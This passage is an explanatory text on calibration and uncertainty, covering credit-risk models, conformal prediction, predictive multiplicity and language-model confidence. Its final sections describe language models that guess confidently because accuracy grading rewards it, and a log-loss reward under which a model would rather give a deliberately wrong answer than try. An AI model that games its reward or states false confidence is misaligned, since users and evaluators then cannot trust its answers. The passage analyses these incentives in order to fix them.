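| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.100 |

The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. It did best on the images, and most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Temperature scaling helped on the images but became less reliable as the distortion increased. For a quarter of the altered versions of CIFAR-10, its error was 0.18 or higher. On the advert data, it did worse than leaving the probabilities unscaled. Calibration on familiar data therefore did not reliably predict calibration on altered data.

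Some inputs belong to none of the classes a network was trained on, but the softmax still assigns those classes probabilities that sum to 1. When Ovadia and colleagues gave images that were not digits to networks trained on handwritten digits, most of the methods they tested still produced confident predictions.

Later networks did not all follow the 2017 pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that a 2021 paper, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the leading image models of its time were better calibrated than their predecessors and coped better with changed data. Hekler and colleagues then compared three older networks with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of the newer networks, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly and had an ECE of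 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older network, classified 81.8% correctly but had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference in calibration, reducing the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021.

Distorting the images made the newer networks less accurate but often better calibrated. Distortion usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it offset the networks' initial underconfidence. Recalibrating on ordinary images first removes that underconfidence. For EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest, compared with no recalibration.

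This pattern did not hold in medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to medical images, and when they distorted pictures of skin lesions, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, even for the newer networks. They suspect that the earlier robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs. Their study covered only a few networks and did not test that explanation. Still, it shows that developers can no longer safely assume that neural networks are overconfident, so they have to measure the direction of the calibration error on their own data.

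### Tabular models and credit

Recalibration is often less useful for tabular models than for image classifiers. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, using the Brier score. A method's win rate is the share of its competitors that it beats in an experiment, on average. They included the original scores as a competitor. The results for yes/no tasks were:

| Type of model | Experiments | Win rate of the best method | Win rate of the original scores |
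|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models | 832 | about 60% | about 50% |
| Newer tabular models | 314 | over 70% | under 50% |
| Image classifiers | 13 | over 80% | under 20% |

For classical tabular models such as random forests, no method consistently improved on the original scores, and some made them worse. Methods that sort scores into bins did well when Berta and colleagues measured ECE, but often worsened the Brier score because they gave different people the same score. Methods that fit a smooth curve, including Platt scaling of the logits, generally did better. The image results are less certain because they come from only three datasets.

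Some newer tabular models are foundation models, which developers train in advance on large collections of tables, many of them artificial. A lender then supplies its own records as examples without retraining the model. *TabTune* (2025), a paper by the developers of a software library for these models, reports an average ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05 for two versions of a model called TabPFN on three groups of datasets. The maximum calibration error was much higher, at about 0.24 to 0.30. Such large errors may come from bins with few cases, but they show that a model with a low ECE can still give very poor estimates for some scores.

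*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) used TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, to classify images and texts from numerical summaries produced by other networks. TabPFN ranked best for calibration on average among the classifiers tested, but temperature scaling brought the others' ECE down to about the same level. A lender choosing a model for its calibration should therefore compare it with recalibrated alternatives.

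*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 was best at ranking borrowers by risk, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional model. But TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that is 142 more defaults than predicted. CatBoost overestimated the rate by 1.27 points on average, while logistic regression, a much simpler model, underestimated it by only 0.08 points.

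Baesens and colleagues consider this bias less important for deciding which loans to approve than for estimating a bank's total losses. Checking for it is a weaker test than checking for full calibration. The invented lender's average score is only 0.6 points below the observed default rate, although its estimate for the riskiest applicants is 10 points too high.

Their main comparison did not test changing conditions, because the training and test cases came from the same records. Ovadia and colleagues' advert data comes closer, but randomly replaced values are a poor imitation of a recession. Suppose a recession raises the default rate among applicants with an original score of 0.20 from 25% to 35%. A score recalibrated to 0.25 on last year's loans would be 10 percentage points too low, and the lender might not notice until many of the new loans had gone unpaid.

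### One person's risk

Calibration compares scores with frequencies in groups, so it can't establish that a score is right for one person. Of the 100 applicants at 0.60, 60 defaulted. All 100 might have had a 60% risk, or 60 might have been certain to default and 40 certain to repay. The score is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and they can't be told apart because each person has only one outcome.

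Sometimes other information shows that a group is mixed. Suppose half of these 100 applicants rent their homes and half own them, and the lender's model ignores housing:

| Applicants scored 0.60 | Number | Defaults | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Owners | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

The score is correct for the group as a whole but wrong by 30 percentage points for both renters and owners. An owner refused at 0.60 would have good reason to complain.

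*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to address this problem. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within many subgroups at once, including overlapping ones such as renters and people under 30. In the example, the lender would have to replace 0.60 with about 0.90 for renters and 0.30 for owners. According to the paper, ignoring such a difference is arguably discriminatory when the groups are clearly identifiable, and correcting it can also make predictions more accurate. The correction would reduce the lender's Brier score by 0.011, nearly three times as much as correcting its three scores to the observed rates.

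An auditor can check for this by calculating the calibration error separately for each subgroup and reporting the worst, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does. Dividing each subgroup's error by the subgroup's size keeps the average from hiding poor calibration in a small subgroup.

However, multicalibration covers only the subgroups that someone has specified and can identify in the data. The renters at 0.90 could still differ in risk, and dividing them further eventually leaves too few people in each group to estimate a rate. Intervals and prediction sets can express some of the remaining uncertainty, but no one can check one person's risk directly against a single outcome.

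### The same confidence from different features

Two models can give the same confidence scores while using different information. In the earlier example of duplicate records, model A uses M and model B uses its copy, M2, but their scores are identical for every real applicant. They have the same reliability diagram, ECE and Brier score, so no test of their confidence on those applicants could show which column either model uses. If the lender's database later stopped updating M2, only model B's scores would get worse.

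Recalibration adds no information about the features either. The methods that Berta and colleagues tested use only a model's output probabilities, so they work on any model. They would give two people with the same original score the same corrected score, even if different features had produced those original scores.

Guo and colleagues argue that good confidence estimates help users decide whether to trust a network whose decisions are hard to interpret. For example, a doctor might reasonably give a second look to a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.55. But the refused applicant could not learn from a score of 0.70, even a calibrated one, that the missed payment mattered.

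A lender that gives both a recalibrated score and feature attributions must also make sure that they match. The refused applicant's Shapley values add up to 0.40, the difference between the original score of 0.80 and the average of 0.40. If the lender corrects the scores to the observed rates, the applicant's score becomes 0.70 and the average becomes 0.406, a difference of 0.294. The lender then has to recompute the attributions for the model and the recalibration step together so that they add up to the new difference.

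## Uncertainty about a probability estimate

Suppose two applicants each receive a default risk of 0.80. For the first, the lender found five comparable past borrowers, of whom four had defaulted. For the second it found 200, of whom 160 had defaulted. The first estimate is much less certain, and the lender can show by how much with a 95% Wilson interval. This contains every true default rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂ in n cases:

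|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Defaults among comparable borrowers | Estimated risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 160 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

If the lender drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The first interval extends well below the refusal threshold of 0.50, so the five records are compatible with a risk low enough for the lender to grant the loan. The second interval lies entirely above the threshold.

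The calculation needs a count of comparable borrowers. Most models don't provide one because they combine information from all their training cases. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to estimate how uncertain a probability is.

### Noise and ignorance

A Wilson interval covers only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Even a known rate of 0.80 would leave aleatoric uncertainty about whether this applicant will default. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data.

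More records of the same kind reduce only epistemic uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example of renters and owners, a lender that ignores housing would treat the difference in their default rates as noise, however many records it collected. Adding housing as a feature would let the model predict much of that difference.

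Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of uncertainty may not matter to somebody who has to decide immediately. It matters more to a lender that can wait, because the lender might collect more records if there are too few, or look for a better feature if the problem is noise.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several models. For example, a developer can train each model on a different random resample of the records. With five records, about a third of the resamples would contain only defaults and give a risk of 1.00, while about a quarter would give 0.60 or less. With 200 records, nearly all would give a risk between 0.74 and 0.86.

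The most common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when p is 0.50. If K models give risks p₁ to p_K, with an average of p̄, then

epistemic = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual models, which serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. For two models:

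| Risks from the two models | Average risk | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 0.65 and 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.610 | 0.112 |

The total is the same in both rows because it depends only on the average. A lender that kept only the average would lose the evidence that the second pair disagreed.

Bayesian methods replace the handful of models with a weighted average over all possibilities. Each weight combines how plausible the possibility was beforehand (the prior) with how well it fits the data. If every default rate is equally plausible beforehand, four defaults among five borrowers give an average risk of 0.71 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.094 bits. With 160 defaults among 200 borrowers, the figures are 0.80 and 0.004 bits. The first estimate is below the observed rate of 0.80 because five records are too few to outweigh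 the prior.

This calculation is easy for a single rate but impractical for a neural network with millions of weights. Developers therefore approximate it, either by using an ensemble of networks or by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

### Objections to the split

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data, or the average entropy in the formula. These are equal only in special cases. The epistemic term is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. In simple simulations where the model was sure to learn the truth eventually, this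 estimate could be far off when data were scarce, which is when a lender would most want to rely on it.

They propose starting with the decision and the loss a mistake would cause. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action, judged by the model's probabilities. Suppose a lender loses 1 unit whether it refuses someone who would have repaid or lends to someone who defaults. At a default risk of 0.80, it should refuse, with an expected loss of 0.20. Finding out which of the models at 0.65 and 0.95 was right would not help, because the lender would refuse in either case and its expected loss would still average 0.20. Removing the uncertainty between the two models is therefore worth nothing for this decision, although the entropy formula gives 0.112 bits. A lender that used the risk to set an interest rate would gain from knowing which model was right.

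Another objection is that defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce can contradict the entropy formula, as Robin Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In a loan version of the proof's example, a lender has lent only to employees. Self-employed applicants either all default or all repay, with equal probability, and the records of employees carry no information about which is true. The formula gives one bit of epistemic uncertainty for a self-employed applicant and no aleatoric uncertainty. A million more records of employees would not reduce this epistemic uncertainty, but a single loan to a self-employed person would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that requires data from a different source. Real lenders face the second kind whenever they refuse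 a whole group of applicants, because they never learn how its members would have repaid.

Ensembles can miss this uncertainty completely. Robin Young shows that under some kinds of training, all the models converge on the same answer, so their disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Under other kinds, the disagreement depends on how widely the developer spread the networks' random starting weights. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low.

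The two estimates are also hard to separate in practice. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods, including deep ensembles, and found a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.999 between each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates. A lender that saw both numbers rise could not tell whether to look for more records or better features. The post also describes a model for which only two possibilities remain, a risk of 0 and a risk of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the possibilities, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of possibilities left.

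Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) defend the split in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They argue that the competing measures don't contradict one another, because each follows from a different loss. Logarithmic loss leads to the entropy formula, and squared error leads to variances. With squared error, the models at 0.65 and 0.95 have a total uncertainty of 0.16, of which 0.0225 is epistemic. Their analysis also produces a third term, bias, for the distance between the average prediction and the truth. If two models agree on 0.80 when the true rate is 0.70, the epistemic term is zero and the error appears only in the bias. Nobody has the true rate needed to compute the bias, so the measures are still insufficient even though they are consistent. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise insist on checking predictions against real outcomes.

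The ICLR post recommends keeping both words, as long as anyone who uses them specifies the quantity and the task. A loan officer would probably find "the models ranged from 0.65 to 0.95" more useful than an epistemic uncertainty of 0.112 bits, and it commits the lender to a weaker claim.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the split altogether. It produces a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, and it works with any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, would work like this for a lender that wants 90% coverage:

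1. Hold out 99 past applicants with known outcomes, whom the model did not see in training.
2. Give each an error score, here one minus the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. An applicant with a risk of 0.80 gets 0.20 after a default and 0.80 after repayment.
3. Sort the error scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new applicant, calculate the error score that each possible outcome would have, and include the outcome in the set if this is no higher than the cut-off.

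With n held-out cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The "+ 1" counts the new applicant. With 99 held-out cases and a 10% miss rate, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and there are no ties, the new error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Ties can only raise the coverage. At this miss rate, with fewer than nine held-out cases, the formula gives a rank larger than n, so the set has to include every outcome.

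The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets. Suppose the 99 applicants default at about the rates that the lender observed in its trial of 800 loans:

| Error score | Applicants | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 71 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 76 |
| 0.80 | 23 | 99 |

The 90th smallest error score is 0.80. Every applicant's set then contains both default and repayment, which is certain to be right and tells the lender nothing. The lender's model cannot predict individual outcomes with 90% reliability, and the sets make that obvious. If the lender accepts 75% coverage, the cut-off is the 75th smallest error score, 0.60, and the sets become more informative:

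| Model's risk | Prediction set | Share of these applicants whose outcome is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | default | 70% |
| 0.60 | default or repayment | 100% |
| 0.20 | repayment | 75% |
| All applicants | | 77% |

Coverage is above 75% overall but only 70% for the applicants at 0.80, who include the refused applicant. This doesn't break the guarantee, which is an average over everyone. *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) explains that a lender can guarantee coverage within each of several fixed groups by calculating a separate cut-off for each. For the applicants at 0.80, the separate cut-off would be 0.80, and their sets would again contain both outcomes. This method can't guarantee coverage for each individual, because no one can form a large enough group of people who are identical in every respect.

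The guarantee is also an average over possible samples of held-out cases. With 99 cases and no ties, the coverage a lender gets from its own sample varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in lending. It would fail if a recession came between the old loans and the new ones, or if the held-out data covered only people who received loans while the cut-off applied to all applicants. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) derives coverage guarantees for some non-exchangeable data, but the guaranteed coverage is reduced by a penalty.

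When the prediction is a number, the error score can be the size of the error, and the set becomes an interval. If a lender predicted the amount it would lose on each loan, and the 90th smallest of 99 errors was £1,200, the interval would be the prediction plus or minus £1,200. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to radiation doses in cancer treatment.

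A prediction set concerns an applicant's outcome, whereas the Wilson interval concerns the rate. With the error score used here, the applicant with five comparable borrowers and the one with 200 would get the same set, because the model gave both a risk of 0.80.

### Equally accurate models that decide differently

An ensemble shows how much a few particular models disagree. A lender could also ask whether any model of nearly the same accuracy would have decided an applicant's case differently. Researchers call the existence of such conflicting models predictive multiplicity. The earlier example of duplicate records had no predictive multiplicity, because its models gave every real applicant the same score.

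Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, compare a baseline model with all the competing models of the same type whose error is within a chosen margin. They define two rates:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose decision would change if one competing model replaced the baseline.
- Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of the competing models.

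Suppose three competing models each change the decisions for ten of 100 applicants, with no overlap between the groups. The discrepancy is 10% and the ambiguity is 30%.

On data from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, Marx and colleagues compared a baseline linear model with others whose error was at most one percentage point higher. A single competing model contradicted the baseline for 17% of people, and 44% received a conflicting prediction from at least one competing model. On a related dataset about violent reoffending, this second measure, called ambiguity, was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. These rates come from a deliberate search for models that disagree, so they are higher than a developer would see by retraining a model a few times. Still, for many defendants the prediction depended on which of several similarly accurate models was chosen.

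Counting changed decisions misses some disagreements between models. Risk estimates of 0.65 and 0.95 for the same applicant both lead to a refusal, although they would justify very different interest rates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) defines ambiguity as the share of people whose risk estimate changes by at least a chosen amount, such as 0.10, under a competing model. If a system declined to predict whenever a competing model's estimate differed from its own by that much, the share of cases left undecided would equal the ambiguity.

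Multiplicity also affects explanations. Marx and colleagues observe that an ambiguity of 44% lets someone produce conflicting explanations for 44% of the predictions. An attribution may perfectly describe why a lender's model refused a loan, even though an equally accurate model would have granted the loan and produced an attribution supporting that decision. Marx and colleagues suggest that evidence of conflicting predictions could keep people from reading too much into a single explanation.

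### Screening attributions by uncertainty

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose using uncertainty to decide which explanation to show, if any:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and report that the model lacks data for this case.
2. If epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual explanation. The case probably lies where the classes mix, so a small change may reverse the prediction.
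3. If both are low, show a feature attribution, which should be stable because the case is far from the other classes.

They tested the second and third rules on ten public tabular datasets, averaging the results over 100 runs. The counterfactual was the nearest training case with a different label, and they measured its distance from the case being explained. For attributions, they made small changes to the case and recorded the largest change in its SHAP values relative to the change in the inputs. They then calculated rank correlations between these measures and aleatoric uncertainty, which they estimated in three ways. If the rules are right, the correlation should be negative for counterfactual distance and positive for SHAP instability. Averaged over the ten datasets, the results were:

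| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Counterfactual distance | SHAP instability, all cases | SHAP instability, without the 30% of cases highest in epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy formula, random forest | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Distances to the centre of each class | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Labels of the nearest training cases | −0.69 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

All the averages had the predicted sign, but the correlations varied widely between datasets. With the entropy formula, the correlation with counterfactual distance ranged from −0.69 to 0.30. Removing cases with high epistemic uncertainty helped considerably with the nearest-neighbour estimate but lowered the average with the entropy formula. On a wine dataset, it raised the nearest-neighbour estimate's correlation with SHAP instability from −0.31 to 0.52.

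The strongest result in the table, a correlation of −0.69, follows partly from how the nearest-neighbour estimate is calculated. The estimate is high when the cases around an applicant have mixed labels, and a case with a different label is then bound to be close. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the counterfactual would be useful to the applicant.

The evidence for withholding explanations is weaker. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations each cut-off would remove, then show the most uncertain case from each of two datasets. One is a glass sample that lies far from the training data on the two features SHAP ranked highest. The other is an unusual image of a handwritten digit whose counterfactual makes no sense. Both are reasonable to reject, but two extreme cases cannot show that rejected explanations are generally worse than those kept.

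Whether to withhold an attribution also depends on who wants it. Zhu and colleagues reason that an explanation describes the model, and that the model represents the world poorly where data are scarce. An auditor may want the attribution for that reason, because it could show which feature led to a refusal based on five records. For the applicant, a notice that the model lacked data would be more honest than a ranking of three features, but the refusal would still rest on too little data. A lender that considers a case too uncertain to explain has good reason to send the decision to a person.

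Other methods keep the explanation and show how uncertain it is. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Slack and others that puts confidence intervals on attributions, and a 2023 method by Marx and others that returns a set of possible explanations. Either would let a lender report that the missed payment clearly mattered, but that it was uncertain whether debt or time in the job mattered more.

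## Confidence expressed by language models

A language model answers in free text, so its confidence is harder to define than that of a loan model with two possible outcomes. Suppose the lender asks a language model when an applicant's employer, a small company, was founded. The lender could get a confidence figure for the answer in four ways:

| Source | How the lender obtains it |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Record the probability the model gave each token as it wrote the answer, then multiply or average them |
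| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of the token "True" |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain" |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree |

The first two methods need access to the model's probabilities, which most commercial systems do not provide. Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage or repeat a question, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

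### Probable wordings and true answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A ten-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.90 therefore has a probability of about 0.35. Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty for length, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer.

One answer can also have many wordings. The model might give these probabilities:

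| Possible answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "2011" | 0.35 |
| "2009" | 0.20 |
| "In 2009" | 0.15 |
| "It was founded in 2009" | 0.15 |
| "The company dates from 2009" | 0.10 |
| Other years | 0.05 |

The most probable single wording is "2011", but the four wordings of 2009 have a total probability of 0.60. A lender that looked only at the most probable wording would mistake 2011 for the year to which the model assigns the highest probability.

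Even 0.60 is only the probability that the model will write 2009, which may differ from the probability that the company was founded in 2009. If many websites had copied the same wrong date, a model trained on them could give that date a probability of 0.95.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures agreement between answers by meaning instead of wording. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). A simple version works like this:

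1. Ask the question several times, with the model choosing its tokens partly at random.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. A second model can do this by checking whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k: H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Suppose six of ten answers mean 2009, three mean 2011 and one means 1998. These groups contribute 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33 bits, so the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant 2009, and 3.32 bits if each meant a different year.

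Entropy over wordings is the same whether differently worded answers agree in meaning or not. Ten differently worded answers have an entropy of 3.32 bits even if all of them mean 2009.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged about 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. But semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so it is zero for a model that gives the same wrong date ten times.

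### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Each answer to these questions is a single token, which avoids the problem of different wordings.

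For questions without multiple-choice options, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its proposed answer being true. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model could often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and keeping only answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy on the tasks tested. Showing the model several of its attempts at a question before asking whether one of them was correct also helped. Without worked examples, the probabilities were less well calibrated, partly because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

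Those were mostly base models, which have learned only to predict text. Post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, turns a base model into an assistant and can damage its calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model on multiple-choice questions and 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found similar damage in their own post-trained models but repaired much of it with temperature scaling, because the token probabilities still contained useful information but were on the wrong scale.

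### Models of 2025 and 2026

For recent models, most of the published figures concern stated confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions with definite answers. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard asks each model for an answer and a confidence estimate, then reports a calibration error in percentage points. This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's results as of 1 May 2026, including:

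| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |

In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. By November 2026, the most accurate model scored 54.8%, with an error of 39. One model in the November list had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46.5%, but an error of 20. Stated confidence can therefore be much better calibrated without any gain in accuracy.

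A model's calibration error can fall without the model getting better at recognizing its mistakes. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, its calibration error falls from 80 to 40 percentage points, although it still gives every answer the same confidence.

The test also exaggerates overconfidence. The organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time answered incorrectly, which favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a July 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The organisers partly replicated this finding. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which increases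 its measured calibration error.

Models may also be overconfident on ordinary professional questions. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* compared stated confidence with correctness for several systems, including two current in 2025. The correlation was −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, neither distinguishable from zero. Stated confidence therefore did not detectably help identify wrong answers, even though ChatGPT-5 scored 78.8% after a correction for guessing.

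Users who don't ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate can judge its confidence only from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that only 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty partly because base models learn to imitate text, and some facts have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the data is correct.

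The second reason is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined were graded this way.

With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the expected score of a guess is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L):

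| Penalty for an error | Answer only if p is above | Expected score at p = 0.30 | Expected score at p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

In a follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a simple agreement check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

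| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check prevented about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 right ones. Most users would welcome that trade, but it would lower GPT-5's score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. The remaining 14% were mostly errors the model made consistently, which agreement cannot detect as a measure of confidence.

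Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering. This is good evidence of overconfidence because it comes from the models' behavior rather than from a percentage they stated.

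The argument about grading is a convincing account of incentives, but it doesn't establish how much of current models' overconfidence comes from leaderboards and how much from other parts of training. Users also rarely specify a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well under stated rules may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

### Training for calibrated statements

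Developers can also change the reward used in training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models often gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing in the same way as accuracy grading. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

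Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals the true chance p that its answer is right. That expected reward is p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases it.

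*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that logarithmic loss, another proper scoring rule, can fail here because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. The model would therefore get a higher reward by giving up. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09 and remains the better choice.

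The Brier reward is related to the penalties in the previous section. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that answers only if its stated confidence is above a threshold, and averages the model's score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average is the Brier reward, apart from a constant and a change of scale. Training with the Brier reward therefore prepares a model for users with very different tolerance for errors.

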